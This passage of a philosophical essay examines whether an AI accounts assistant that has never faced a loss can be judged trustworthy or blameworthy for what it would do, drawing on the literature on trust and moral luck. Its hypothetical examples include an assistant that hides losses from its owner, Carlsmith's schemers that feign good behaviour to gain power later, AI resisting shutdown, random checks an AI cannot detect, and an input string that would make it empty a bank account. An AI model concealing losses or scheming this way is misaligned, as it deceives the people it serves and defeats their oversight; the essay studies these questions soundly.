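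Kelp and Simion answer that, on most views, acts beyond duty still carry some kind of obligation. Where there is none, they think such an act makes no difference to trustworthiness. If two nurseries have identical records, but one gives the children a sticker every Friday, parents may prefer that one without considering it more trustworthy. The sticker example is convincing, but disclosing a large loss is different because the finance director depends on the assistant to do it. A strong disposition to disclose the loss would protect her just as well without an obligation. An obligation would mainly give her grounds for complaint if the assistant failed to disclose it.

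Choi also doubts that having a function creates an obligation. He imagines a bioengineer who creates a woman with a mind set on navigating vehicles, and she survives because she is good at it. She has no obligation to navigate, so it is unclear why a satnav would. Kelp and Simion answer him with the uninstalled satnav, but that example only limits when the obligation applies. It doesn't explain why the woman has no obligation even in normal conditions. Carter is less troubled, because rejecting the idea would mean denying either that AI systems have functions or that functions give rise to norms, and he thinks either denial would be hard to defend. Perhaps the obligation is only the kind a heart has to pump blood. We could then say that an assistant that hides losses is working badly, but not that it is doing wrong.

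These objections concern which dispositions matter for trustworthiness. None of them requires a system to have displayed the disposition first.

### Goodwill, virtue and commitment

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would agree that it makes sense to talk of trusting things like robots only if that trust shares important features with trust between people. Annette Baier holds that trust between people depends on goodwill. In Simion and Kelp's summary of her view, a trustworthy person reliably fulfils her commitments out of goodwill towards the person trusting her, which is why her failure can be a betrayal.

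Baier's account explains the trust people place in friends rather well. A friend who has never faced an emergency has still shown goodwill on many ordinary days, and the only open question is how far that goodwill would extend in one. But if the accounts assistant has no goodwill, it isn't trustworthy, and eight clean months or any number of tests couldn't change that. An assistant that would report every loss and one that would hide every loss both fail Baier's condition. They differ in reliability, and that difference is what the director most needs to know.

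Simion and Kelp consider this too human-centred. They quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn's remark that people often trust without knowing much about the other party's psychology, as long as it has the traits needed to do the job. They also suggest that an AI might be capable of betrayal, borrowing an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but they have no right to feel betrayed if he doesn't, because no norm requires it of him. An AI is subject to norms because it has functions, so its users are entitled to expect it to meet those norms, not just to predict that it will. But people are also entitled to expect a lift to function properly, and few feel betrayed when it gets stuck, so betrayal seems to require more than a broken norm.

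Nancy Potter's account is more demanding, because she treats trustworthiness as a virtue. A trustworthy person's character is such that she can be counted on to take care of what others entrust to her. If Alvarez's thesis of Dependence is true, on Potter's account nobody is trustworthy before displaying trustworthiness, although looking after small things might be enough to display it. So the new babysitter might be safe on her first evening without yet being trustworthy. Someone who accepts Potter's account but rejects Dependence could call her trustworthy when she arrives. The accounts assistant has had money entrusted to it every day for eight months, so it has had some opportunity to display the trait, if a program can have a virtue.

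Motives don't matter on Hawley's own account. Metapsychology's *How To Be Trustworthy*, a review of her book, quotes her view that to be trustworthy is "to live up to one's commitments". Judged only by its record, the accounts assistant would be perfectly trustworthy, since it has never had a loss to report. But Hawley also thinks that trustworthy people are careful about which commitments they take on. A bookkeeper who promises to report losses but would not do so has been careless with her promise, even if no loss ever occurs. So Hawley's account also seems to depend partly on what someone would do.

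Simion and Kelp doubt that Hawley's account can be extended to AI. A program's commitments would have to come from its design, so a badly designed program could meet all of them. They also object that someone can count as trustworthy on the account by avoiding commitments. A self-driving car that refused every destination would leave no commitment unfulfilled, but nobody would call it trustworthy.

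Fei Song defends the goodwill account by applying trust to networks that contain AI. According to Kelp and Simion, Song holds that current AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, and that people can trust such a network if its members with goodwill are trustworthy and its other parts are reliable. The finance director would trust her auditors and the vendor's staff, and rely on the assistant. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if every part of it is reliable or well-meaning. The director would also still have to find out whether the assistant would hide a loss, even if it has never hidden one, because an assistant that would do so isn't reliable in the way she needs.

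### Being trustworthy and being justifiably trusted

Kelp and Simion imagine an entirely trustworthy person whom a practical joker has surrounded with misleading evidence of untrustworthiness. Nobody who sees only that evidence ought to trust her, though she deserves trust. They compare the difference between deserving trust and being justifiably trusted to the difference between truth and justified belief. The opposite case is more worrying for the finance director, who may have excellent reasons to trust an assistant that would hide a loss.

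The owner of a fire extinguisher that has never been used needs other kinds of evidence to trust it. Kelp and Simion say that people trust a car because it is a reputable make, nearly new and well maintained, and distrust a neighbour's old car that hasn't passed a safety test in years. The extinguisher's owner can appeal to its design, to other extinguishers of the same model that have put out fires, and to how this one behaves when there is no fire, such as whether its gauge shows the right pressure.

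Design is much weaker evidence of a disposition in a language model than in a fire extinguisher. An engineer knows why an extinguisher discharges when someone squeezes the handle. Carlsmith notes that programmers who code a system directly also understand its mechanism from the start, but training produces a network whose workings its developers then have to investigate. The vendor's specification for the accounts assistant may state that the assistant must report all losses. On Simion and Kelp's account, that helps establish that the assistant is obliged to report them. It is only modest evidence that the assistant is disposed to, because the specification describes what the vendor was trying to produce.

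What kind of system an AI is gives better evidence about its behaviour when the kind is narrow. An assistant at another company with the same weights and similar instructions is close to a duplicate of the director's, so its honest reports are some evidence about hers. An unrelated language model's honest reports are much weaker evidence. With people, the relevant kind is often humanity as a whole, and Carlsmith's confidence in Bob is reasonable partly because other people's motives are familiar. Carlsmith thinks AI systems may have motives quite unlike human ones, which would make their behaviour in new situations harder to predict, but he doesn't think they would have to be human-like to be safe. An image classifier can recognise cats reliably, even in unfamiliar pictures, without recognising them as people do.

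The director might also look at the assistant's behaviour in related cases, such as the forty small mistakes it has admitted. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith compares an AI motivated by honesty with one motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that leads to honest behaviour throughout training and testing but differs from honesty in certain other cases, so the two AIs' records don't distinguish them. Carlsmith's point is partly reassuring, because schmonesty may still agree with honesty in the new cases that matter, just as two honest people can disagree about strange hypothetical cases and both be honest in ordinary life. But if the two concepts differ when admitting a mistake is expensive, forty admissions of trivial errors are little evidence that the assistant would admit to a loss of £40,000. Tests closer to the real case would help more, though a modest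 number of them can easily miss a rare failure.

Related conduct is even weaker evidence if the system is trying to mislead its observers. Carlsmith calls an AI a schemer if it behaves well as part of a strategy for gaining power later. A schemer tries to behave just as a safe AI would, so good behaviour alone does little to rule scheming out. People can deceive their friends in this way too, but Carlsmith points out that researchers can study an AI far more thoroughly than anyone studies a person, by running it on huge numbers of inputs and varying one detail at a time. He thinks it may not be that hard to reach a point where people trust an AI of roughly human ability more than they would trust a human to refuse a chance to take over the world.

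Some philosophers think trust can be justified without any such evidence. Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023), in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation*, argue that if a norm requires someone to do something, others are entitled to trust them to do it unless there are reasons not to. This fits everyday life, where people ask strangers for directions without checking their credentials. If functional norms count, the finance director might also be entitled to trust her assistant on its first morning. But norms between people make compliance more likely, because people usually know about them and have something to lose by breaking them. The accounts assistant may have nothing to lose. A norm requiring it to report losses makes it more likely to do so only if training or instructions have made it responsive to the norm, and the director would want evidence of that.

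People also sometimes trust others in the hope of making them more trustworthy, as when parents leave a teenager in charge of the house. McLeod (2020), in *Notes to Trust*, calls this therapeutic trust and says it may rest on little evidence. It can succeed because the teenager may respond to being trusted. Since the accounts assistant's weights don't change in use, the director's trust can affect it only through what appears in its input.

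### Whether distrust needs less evidence

Someone can lack trust in a system without distrusting it. A chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* (2020) draws this distinction for people. Distrusting a person means thinking badly of them, but deciding not to rely on someone for something, such as good company at parties, need not insult their character. Distrust in this sense needs its own evidence. By Tuesday, a bookkeeper who started on Monday has earned neither the director's trust nor her distrust.

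Precautions need less evidence than either attitude, because skipping a needed precaution can do more harm than taking an unnecessary one. Suppose an independent check of the ledger costs £200 and would recover any hidden loss of £40,000. The check is worth paying for if the chance of such a loss is more than 1 in 200, so the director can think the assistant is very probably honest and still order it. With a person, she might hesitate because constant checking can be insulting and can sour a good working relationship. That reason is weaker with a program, unless programs have feelings.

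Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI often treat bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that making AI safe is hard, but don't treat good behaviour there as evidence that it is easy. He is right that both should count, but they need not count equally. Suppose an assistant is either a concealer that hides 60 per cent of its losses or an honest assistant that accidentally leaves out 1 per cent. An unreported loss is 60 times as likely from the concealer, while a reported loss is only about two and a half times as likely from the honest assistant (99 per cent against 40). One unreported loss can therefore outweigh several reported ones without any double standard. The assistant had no losses in its first eight months, so that period provides neither kind of evidence.

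### Inputs that an AI never meets

Carlsmith is mainly concerned with much larger dangers than a false ledger. He calls behaviour such as resisting shutdown or trying to take over the world "rogue", and calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI a real option of going rogue successfully. Developers can't safely test an AI on dangerous inputs, because if it goes rogue they may not get another try. They have to infer how it would behave on those inputs from how it behaves on safe ones.

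He makes the task somewhat easier by limiting what safety requires. An AI must behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every one that someone could construct. Even on those inputs, it may behave strangely as long as it does nothing catastrophic. The requirement also depends on the AI's surroundings and abilities, since people can remove some dangerous options instead of trusting the AI to refuse them. In the accounts office, for example, the bank could require a second signature on large payments.

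A tendency that would show only on inputs the AI never meets is harmless in one sense. If a certain meaningless string of a hundred tokens would make the assistant empty the company's bank account, but nobody ever enters that string, the company loses no money. But Simion and Kelp's standard concerns how strongly a system is disposed to do what it ought to do, and not only what eventually happens to it.

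But nobody knows in advance every input that an AI will receive. The director can ignore the meaningless string only because she has good reason to think it won't come up, and she has no such reason to ignore double payments. If thousands of companies use the same model, an event that is rare at each company will happen fairly often across all of them. Some people also choose inputs deliberately, and a dishonest supplier who learned of the string could print it on an invoice. How the assistant would act in cases that never arise can also be evidence of how it will act in cases that do. If it would hide a loss of £39,000, the director should worry that it would also hide a loss of £40,000, even if only the second ever occurs.

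Carlsmith describes a way to narrow the gap between tested and untested cases. If overseers can examine only a small random sample of an AI's work, and the AI can't tell which pieces they will examine, then the unexamined work needn't differ in kind from what they have already seen. The finance director could have someone check the ledger on randomly chosen Fridays without the assistant knowing. An assistant that hides losses mainly when nobody is looking would then be unable to tell when that was. She would still learn nothing directly about how it handles large losses until one occurred.

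Suppose the company retires the assistant after six years. It never paid an invoice twice, but if it had, it would have hidden the second payment. Judged only by the situations it met, it was safe. On Simion and Kelp's account, if it had an obligation to report losses, it was untrustworthy in that respect the whole time. The director may have been justified in relying on it, given what she knew, and she lost nothing by it. But if she recommends the same model to a friend whose suppliers often send their invoices twice, the friend may well lose money.

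## Can anyone be blamed for what they would have done?

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined two judges who would each freely take a bribe if someone offered it. Only one gets an offer, and he takes the money. Hartman, in *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility*, calls him Judge Actual and his colleague Judge Counterfactual. Most people would blame Judge Actual more, although the two men differ only because one happened to be offered a bribe.

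Circumstantial luck is luck in the moral tests a person happens to face. In a 1979 article, Thomas Nagel gave the example of Germans who collaborated with the Nazis. Some of them might have led harmless lives if their employers had sent them to Argentina in 1929.

### Why both judges might deserve equal blame

Many philosophers are drawn to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the control principle, that we may morally assess people for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. If a woman steps on your toes because someone pushed her, you stop blaming her when you find out. The principle seems to imply that we should not morally assess two people differently if the only other differences between them come from factors beyond their control. On this view, the two judges are equally blameworthy, because neither controlled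 who got the offer.

Letting both judges off would make them equal, but as Hanna (2012) points out in *Moral Luck Defended*, any wrongdoer has a possible twin whom lucky circumstances kept from doing wrong, so the same reasoning would let everybody off. Anyone who still wants to blame Judge Actual has to find something about Judge Counterfactual that makes him just as bad. Judge Counterfactual has taken no money and made no plans to take any, so the only candidate seems to be the counterfactual that he would have taken the bribe.

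The philosopher Michael Zimmerman accepts this. He separates the scope of someone's responsibility, meaning what they are responsible for, from its degree. On his view, Judge Actual is responsible for taking a bribe and Judge Counterfactual is not, but they are equally blameworthy. Judge Counterfactual is blameworthy because he would freely have taken the bribe, even though there is nothing he is blameworthy for. Zimmerman calls this being blameworthy *tout court*.

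Zimmerman allows that someone can be blameworthy because of what they would have done, even if the act would have been out of character or they would have done it only if their character had been different. So he isn't evaluating Judge Counterfactual's character. Suppose George shoots Henry over some insults. Georg doesn't shoot Henrik, but only because Georg is too timid, or because he is deaf and never heard Henrik's insults. If Georg would otherwise have freely fired, Zimmerman considers him just as responsible as George.

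Some philosophers reach the same verdict on the judges by appealing to character. They hold what Hartman, in *Accepting Moral Luck*, calls the Character View, that people are fundamentally blameworthy only for their character traits, and they think the two judges have the same corrupt character. This view bases blame directly on dispositions, but it conflicts with Alvarez's thesis of Dependence. If people have a trait only once they have displayed it, and Judge Counterfactual has never even daydreamed about a bribe, then he isn't yet corrupt and can't be blameworthy for corruption. Zimmerman avoids this problem because his argument relies only on what the judge would have done, whether or not that reflects a trait.

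### Ignorance about the untested

People blame Judge Actual more, which is puzzling if the judges are equally blameworthy. In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, Enoch and Marmor attribute this mostly to ignorance about what someone would have done. In their example, Green and White are each determined to kill Orange, and Green kills him first. Green tells White that White is just as bad, and White replies that nobody will ever know for sure. Enoch and Marmor find the reply annoying but very much to the point.

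Enoch and Marmor also observe that people condemn a would-be wrongdoer more harshly the closer he came to acting. They explain this by taking coming close as evidence that he would have gone through with it. But people might instead be blaming him for his intentions and preparations, since someone who comes close usually has more of both. Enoch and Marmor think their explanation does better in some cases without significant preparations or intentions.

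Enoch and Marmor distinguish being blameworthy from being a suitable target for reactions such as punishment and public condemnation. Those reactions need reasons of their own, even when we know what someone would have done. In their example about praise, Debbie risks her life to save a drowning child, and Edward would have done the same but never gets the chance. Even if everybody were convinced of this about Edward, they would have reason to celebrate only Debbie, because her story gives other people an example to follow. Similarly, there may be good reasons to punish only Judge Actual even if both judges are equally blameworthy.

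### Blame for what could easily have happened

In *A Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, Peels supposes that if he had been a fifteenth-century Aztec priest, he would freely have killed a peasant as a sacrifice. Zimmerman's view then seems to imply that Peels is as blameworthy today as a priest who really did so. Peels tries to avoid this result by looking more closely at what luck is.

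On his definition, an event is lucky or unlucky for someone if and only if it is beyond their control, it matters to them, and it happens in the actual world but not in a wide class of nearby possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and it is nearby if it resembles the actual world in the relevant respects. People aren't usually lucky to find their car where they left it, because car theft is rare. But they are lucky if ten people set out to steal it that day and accidents stopped them all.

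Peels applies the definition to three men. Heinrich betrays a Jew to the Nazis. His brother Karl would do the same, but happens not to know where anyone is hiding. Alex lives in Australia about sixty years later, and would have betrayed someone only if he had lived in the wartime Netherlands and had a different character. Peels thinks Karl is as blameworthy as Heinrich, because Karl could easily have known of a hiding place. Alex would have betrayed someone only in a very different world, so his innocence isn't a matter of luck, and he deserves less blame than the brothers, if he deserves any.

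Peels also rejects the idea that someone can be blameworthy *tout court*, without being blameworthy for anything. In his view, Karl is blameworthy for being a man who would turn a Jew in if he learned of a hiding place. This comes close to blaming Karl for an undisplayed disposition.

### Too many crimes, and the wrong kind

Hartman objects that this sort of blame can extend to acts quite unlike anything the person has ever done. His example is mild-mannered Sandra, who in some very different life would freely organise the deaths of hundreds of thousands of people. She hardly seems as blameworthy as someone who has carried out a genocide. Peels can reply that Sandra's crimes are in a distant world, so Hartman adds a case that involves nearby worlds. Ben is an ordinary man who has never hurt anyone, and whose parents happened not to board a certain plane. In most nearby worlds they do board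 it, they die because of the maintenance crew's errors, and Ben kills several of the airline's employees in revenge. Ben is therefore still open to blame under Peels's restriction.

Kosterec (2024), in *On the Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, defends Peels by arguing that his definition of luck doesn't apply to Ben, because a lucky event has to happen in the actual world and the crash does not. But the lucky event is surely that Ben's parents missed the plane, which did happen and happens in few nearby worlds. Karl is lucky in the same way not to know of a hiding place, so if Peels's account doesn't cover Ben, it is hard to see how it covers Karl. Kosterec grants that an amended version of the case would be a problem for Peels, and notes that a small difference in starting conditions can put someone in a completely different situation even in a nearby world.

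Hartman also objects that Zimmerman's view makes everyone infinitely blameworthy, because there are infinitely many situations a person might have faced and they would have acted wrongly in a great many of them. It makes everyone infinitely praiseworthy too. What people actually do would then make almost no difference to their moral record, which would remove one reason to behave well. Zimmerman concedes that his view "opens up the floodgates" to both praise and blame.

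Peels limits how blameworthy people turn out to be by counting only nearby situations and by denying that blameworthiness adds up the way weight does. He compares it to interest, since someone who is interested in more subjects isn't necessarily more interested. So someone can be blameworthy for many things without being highly blameworthy. But then something else must determine the degree of blameworthiness. If it were the worst thing a person is blameworthy for, for example, Ben would still count as a murderer.

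Peels blames people for what they are like, so their actual choices matter to the extent that those choices shape what they are like. Hartman thinks this makes some choices matter far too much. A single lie that helped turn someone into a liar could make them blameworthy in virtue of a vast number of lies they never told. Kosterec sees no problem, since people normally think that actual choices matter a great deal. They do, but they don't normally think that one lie matters this much.

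Hartman's last moral objection rests on the view that blame protests against something the wrongdoer's conduct implies. In the example, Charles enjoys gambling but has never been reckless. If he lost his job, he would go to the nearest casino and lose the family's savings, although this would be out of character. An angel tells his wife Jan this, and she resents him for it. But Charles has done nothing to imply that it is all right to treat a wife this way, and he thinks gambling away one's savings is repugnant. He would find Jan's resentment baffling.

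The objection is strong against blaming people for acts that would be out of character. It is weaker against blaming a judge who sees nothing wrong with bribes and would take one without hesitation, since his colleagues could already protest against that attitude. But they would be blaming him for his attitude, and it doesn't follow that they should blame him as much as if he had taken the money.

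### Whether there are truths about free choices

All of this assumes there is a truth about what Judge Counterfactual would have done. Libertarians about free will, who believe that people make free choices and that nothing determines them in advance, have reason to doubt it. The judge never made the choice, so the choice can't make the counterfactual true, and his character doesn't settle what he would have chosen. David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals leads to the same doubt. On that theory, the judge would have taken the bribe only if he takes it in all the possible worlds most like ours in which somebody offers it. If nothing determines his choice, he refuses in some of those worlds, even though they match the others exactly until the moment he decides.

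Hartman claims only that relying on such counterfactuals is risky, not that these arguments succeed. Alvin Plantinga, who defends the counterfactuals, finds it clearer that some of them are true than that every such truth needs something to make it true. Someone could also give up libertarianism. If a person's character and situation determine what they choose, there is a definite answer about the judge. But then, Hartman argues, factors beyond anyone's control determine every choice. A person who can accept that much luck has little reason to rule out luck in circumstances.

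Zimmerman falls back on probabilities. Suppose Georg has Henrik in his sights but sneezes and misses his only chance to shoot, and there is a 99 per cent probability that he would have fired had he not sneezed. Zimmerman says that either Georg is 99 per cent as responsible as George, or there is a 99 per cent chance that he is just as responsible.

Hanna replies that Zimmerman confuses two claims. The first is that it is probably true that Georg would have killed Henrik. This still assumes that there may be a truth about what Georg would have done, which the critics deny. The second is that Georg would probably have killed Henrik. This requires only a fact about probabilities, but it doesn't imply that Georg is 99 per cent as blameworthy as George. Hartman illustrates this with Owen, who is planning to kill a rival and is 99 per cent likely to do it when he gets the chance. When the chance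 comes, Owen freely decides not to. It is still true that he would probably have killed his rival in that situation. If blame followed from that probability, he would still be 99 per cent as blameworthy as an attempted murderer, which is absurd.

### A man who avoids McDonald's

Jimmy has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows that he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he makes sure not to. Hanna thinks Jimmy is plainly less culpable than someone who breaks such a promise, even though Jimmy would break his too if he drove past. A defender of Zimmerman might say that counterfactuals matter only when a person can't control whether they get into the situation. On that view, if the restaurant closed down, Jimmy could no longer control whether he drove past it while it was open, so he would suddenly become as culpable as a promise-breaker.

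Peels answers that Jimmy is less blameworthy than a man who would drive to the restaurant, because it is also true that Jimmy would freely avoid it. This seems right about Jimmy. But it means blameworthiness depends on many counterfactuals together, and Peels doesn't explain how to combine them when some are to the person's credit and others are not.

Hanna's other example is Jenny, who grew up in an isolated utopia and never developed the traits that would help her resist tyranny. She would collaborate under conditions like those of Nazi Germany. Hanna connects culpability with responding too weakly to good reasons. Jenny has no strong reason to worry about how she would behave under a tyranny she will almost certainly never face, so he denies that she is as culpable as a collaborator. Peels agrees, because the world in which she collaborates is far from her own. He adds that Jenny can't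 control how she would have turned out if she had grown up in Nazi Germany. If a time machine could take her there with her present character, she could affect how she would behave by becoming a kinder person now. Peels thinks that in this case she might be as blameworthy as someone who actually collaborated.

Hanna also argues that the control principle doesn't imply its corollary about comparisons. Each judge controlled what he did with the options he had. We can assess both on that basis, and the principle doesn't require them to have had the same options. Hanna also doubts the usual defence of the corollary, that it would be unfair to blame people unequally because of luck. If one person happens to walk past a drowning baby and another never does, their opportunities for heroism are unequal, but it isn't obvious that anyone has been unfair.

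For those who still feel that it is unfair, Philip Swenson has a proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with another rescue. Alice comes across a drowning child, and Claire, walking along the same river, does not. Suppose Alice is 90 per cent likely to save the child and would deserve 10 units of praise for it, but would deserve 90 units of blame if she didn't. Her expected desert is

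0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0

and Claire, who faces no test, also has an expected desert of zero. So meeting the child gives Alice no advantage in advance, and what she ends up deserving depends on what she does. The result depends on choosing figures that balance, though Swenson can say that an easy good deed really does deserve little praise and failing to do it a great deal of blame.

Hanna's position on the judges seems the most reasonable. Judge Counterfactual may be blameworthy for whatever greed or contempt for the law he actually has, but he is less blameworthy than Judge Actual because he has never taken a bribe. Accepting this view means accepting that luck can affect how much blame someone deserves.

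### Running the accounts assistant a thousand times

If we suppose that an AI system can deserve blame, which is a separate question, a language model is a useful test of these arguments because we can run it many times on the same description of a situation, whereas nobody can put Judge Counterfactual through the same afternoon repeatedly. For example, the finance director's vendor can run the accounts assistant a thousand times on a description of the Friday after a double payment. If the assistant hides the loss in 600 of those runs, its probability of hiding a loss when given that description is very likely between 57 and 63 per cent.

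The objection that there are no truths about what someone would have done is therefore much weaker here. The assistant's weights make it true that it would probably hide the loss, and the vendor can measure that probability. If the program picks each token at random, there is still no truth about what the assistant would have done on a particular Friday. The vendor could usually make the answer definite by fixing the random numbers in advance, much as there would be a definite answer about the judge if the judge's choice were determined.

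Sampling also lets us check Enoch and Marmor's appeal to ignorance. Suppose one copy of the assistant has hidden a real loss, and an identical copy with the same instructions has never had a loss to hide but hides one in 600 of 1,000 test runs. The director now knows a good deal about what the second copy would do. If she still thinks the first copy deserves more blame, ignorance can't be the whole explanation. She might doubt that the test description is close enough to a real Friday, but then a more realistic description should reduce the difference in how much she blames them. If it doesn't, that would be some evidence for Hanna's view that the act itself matters.

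Owen's case looks different too. Suppose the vendor runs the assistant twice on the same input, and it reports the loss in one run and hides it in the other. The runs differ only in the random numbers the program drew, which the assistant doesn't control. By the corollary of the control principle, the runs are equally blameworthy, even though one produced an honest report. This sort of conclusion is absurd for Owen because he himself decided against murder. It is less clear that the honest run involved any decision beyond the random draw. One could say that both runs reflect the same tendency and share whatever blame it deserves, but that only one contains a concealment. Hanna's position draws the same distinction between the judges.

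Hartman's complaints about the kind and number of imagined acts are more serious for a language model. A persistent user can get almost any model to behave badly with some contrived input, such as a request wrapped in an elaborate story. (Whether conduct that a tester has provoked this way should count at all is partly a question about entrapment.) A model has finitely many possible inputs, so its blame wouldn't be infinite. But there are so many that if even a tiny share of them would produce something vicious, what the assistant has actually done would make almost no difference to its total blame. This would be true even of an assistant that reports every loss it causes. By this standard, nearly every model is guilty of an enormous number of crimes, so the standard doesn't help the director tell one model from another.

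The crimes would also have little to do with bookkeeping. A page of instructions can turn the accounts assistant into a character who writes threatening letters, whereas Peels would have needed a different childhood in a different century to become an Aztec priest. Zimmerman moves from what people would do in other circumstances to what they would do with another character. That may look like an extravagant step for people, but it is hardly a step for a language model, because the instructions that set the character are part of the input.

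### How easily the assistant could have had a loss to hide

Peels's restriction looks like the obvious remedy. The accounts assistant could easily have paid an invoice twice, but it would have received instructions to threaten people only after a strange chain of events. To apply the restriction, we have to decide how near a situation must be, and in what respect.

Suppose the company pays 200 invoices a month, or 1,600 in eight months, and that one invoice in every 1,000 arrives twice and gets paid twice. The chance of at least one double payment in that time is

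1 − 0.999¹⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

so the assistant had a loss in about 80 per cent of the ways those months could have gone. If those count as the nearby worlds, its clean record is lucky by Peels's definition, and it is as blameworthy as a copy that hid a loss. Now suppose the suppliers are more careful and the rate is one in 10,000. The chance falls to about 15 per cent. A clean record is what one would expect, so it doesn't seem to be lucky, and the blame disappears or at least shrinks.

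The assistant's weights and its tendency to hide losses are the same in both cases, and it has no control over how often suppliers send an invoice twice. Peels wanted to keep luck from affecting how blameworthy anyone is, but on his account the suppliers' habits would affect how blameworthy the assistant is. He might say that 15 per cent is still near enough, since he deliberately leaves nearness vague, but he would then face the same difficulty at 2 per cent, or wherever the boundary lies.

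Even people who have studied the definition closely can find it hard to apply. Kosterec holds that it covers a judge who is never offered a bribe, but not a judge who is often offered bribes and happens not to be on one occasion. One might have expected the reverse, since the second judge could easily have been offered one that day.

Nearness can mean similarity or likelihood, and for software a situation can have one without the other. Printing the meaningless string that would make the assistant empty the bank account on an invoice would change the input very little, so the situation is similar to an ordinary Friday. But if nobody has discovered what the string does, the situation is very unlikely. Likelihood seems the better measure. It includes double payments and leaves out the string, unless fraudsters start sharing it and make it a realistic danger.

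That is a sensible way for the director to decide which situations to worry about. She ought to care how often suppliers send invoices twice and whether fraudsters know about the string. But the same approach is a much less sensible way to measure blame, because the assistant would become more blameworthy when the fraudsters found the string, even though nothing about the assistant had changed.

Peels's remarks about Jenny suggest a more basic reason why his account may not apply to the assistant. He excuses her if she has no control over being someone who would collaborate. A person who would hide a loss can often do something about it, for instance by making a habit of admitting small mistakes. The assistant's weights don't change when it admits a mistake, and although a note in its records might change what it does on Friday, nothing suggests that it could decide to become more honest.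 If it has no control over being an assistant that would hide a loss, then by Peels's standard it isn't blameworthy for that, however easily a double payment could have happened. The people who trained it had some control over what it would do.

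## Can an AI system be blamed, and what exactly would be blamed?

Suppose a printing firm's AI accounts assistant pays a £40,000 invoice twice, books the second payment under sundry costs and leaves it out of Friday's report. When the firm's owner discovers this months later, she is angry with the assistant, though she could have been angry with the vendor that sold it to her, or with herself for not checking the ledger. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense for her to be angry with the assistant.

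### What blame is for

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that an AI system can be blamed. They ask what blame does for people and whether it could do the same when directed at an AI system. They consider only systems that are agents in a minimal sense, meaning that they have states that represent how things are, states that work as goals, and the ability to act on both. They assume that many existing systems qualify. Being a minimal agent doesn't settle whether blaming a system makes sense, because toddlers and many animals are minimal agents too.

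Blame might give the guilty what they deserve. Altehenger and Menges doubt that making wrongdoers suffer is good at all, and they think it would be hard to hurt an AI system by blaming it anyway, since it probably has no conscious experience.

They are more hopeful about changing behaviour. A human supervisor could review complaints about a system and reprogram it, or the system could learn directly from examples of blame. This might work better than it does with people, because a program that has learned from blame won't lapse through weakness of will or try to blame somebody else. But this feedback covers only the misconduct that somebody notices. If the owner complains only about the concealments she finds, her complaints could teach an assistant to hide losses more carefully.

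Blame also starts conversations about right and wrong. Altehenger and Menges accept that current AI systems can't properly take part in these, because they can't explain or justify what they did. But people still learn from discussing the wrongs of slaveholders who died long ago. Blame can also be a form of protest, even when its target can't listen. If a self-driving car puts its customers' speed ahead of pedestrians' safety, pedestrians who blame it are standing up for themselves and showing others what they value.

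Finally, people use blame to adjust their relationships, an idea that Altehenger and Menges take from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. They imagine that Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, gets careless about the staff plan, and his employer gives the job to someone else. If a program replaced Stevens and began hunting for bargains online instead of attending to the staff plan, the household would stop relying on it in much the same way.

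Altehenger and Menges conclude that people have a *pro tanto* reason to blame AI systems, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh. For example, blaming the assistant might distract the owner from a vendor who deserves the blame more. One objection is that blaming something that isn't blameworthy isn't fully appropriate, however useful it might be. Altehenger and Menges reply that blaming the innocent is usually wrong because it harms them, and blame probably doesn't harm an AI system.

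Even if that reply works, it is unclear what blame adds. The owner can complain to the vendor, stop using the assistant and warn other firms without resenting the assistant, just as she might with a faulty boiler. It may be easier to protest against an assistant that puts reassuring reports ahead of true ones than against a boiler, which has no goals, but she could address that protest to the vendor. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, doubts that blame is a good way to get these benefits even among people, and points to evidence that blame does harm.

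An undisplayed disposition could be enough for many of the benefits. Suppose the finance director learns that her assistant, which has never caused a loss, would probably hide one. She can already stop relying on it, ask the vendor to retrain it and tell other directors what she thinks of its priorities. But the same reasoning would give Jan some reason to resent her husband Charles for savings he never gambled away, if her resentment would do some good. Altehenger and Menges could answer that resentment hurts Charles and wouldn't hurt the assistant. That is a reason to spare Charles, but it doesn't make the assistant more at fault than he is.

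In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024), Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that an AI system's behaviour can manifest its quality of will, which is roughly how far it cares about the right things, and that the system can be blameworthy for that behaviour. On this view, the printing firm's assistant might be blameworthy because its report manifests indifference to the truth. The director's assistant can't be blameworthy for hiding a loss, because it hasn't hidden one. If it has shown the same indifference in a smaller matter, such as by presenting a guess as a checked figure, it could be blameworthy for that.

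### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models are not the kind of thing that can be morally responsible, because responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Someone who deliberately deceives a colleague has made such a commitment and can defend or disown it, while someone who injures a colleague during an epileptic seizure has made no such commitment.

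Keshet thinks commitment requires intrinsic intentionality, which means having thoughts that are about things without anyone else interpreting them. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if the yard is empty, because the thought means something to that person. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty but not mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only because people read it that way. An agent must also be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet thinks language models meet neither condition, because they learn statistical relations between words without grasping what the words refer to, and they neither endorse nor disown their outputs.

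The same input can produce different responses on different runs, which may look like choosing between options. Keshet argues that the program is only drawing tokens at random from a probability distribution, and that randomness makes an action unpredictable without making it anyone's own. The point about randomness is convincing, but it doesn't show that models can't choose. The vendor could remove the randomness by setting the program to always take the most probable token, and Keshet would still deny that the assistant chose anything. If a model weighs reasons, it presumably does so while computing the probabilities, so Keshet's case against choice depends on what happens in that computation.

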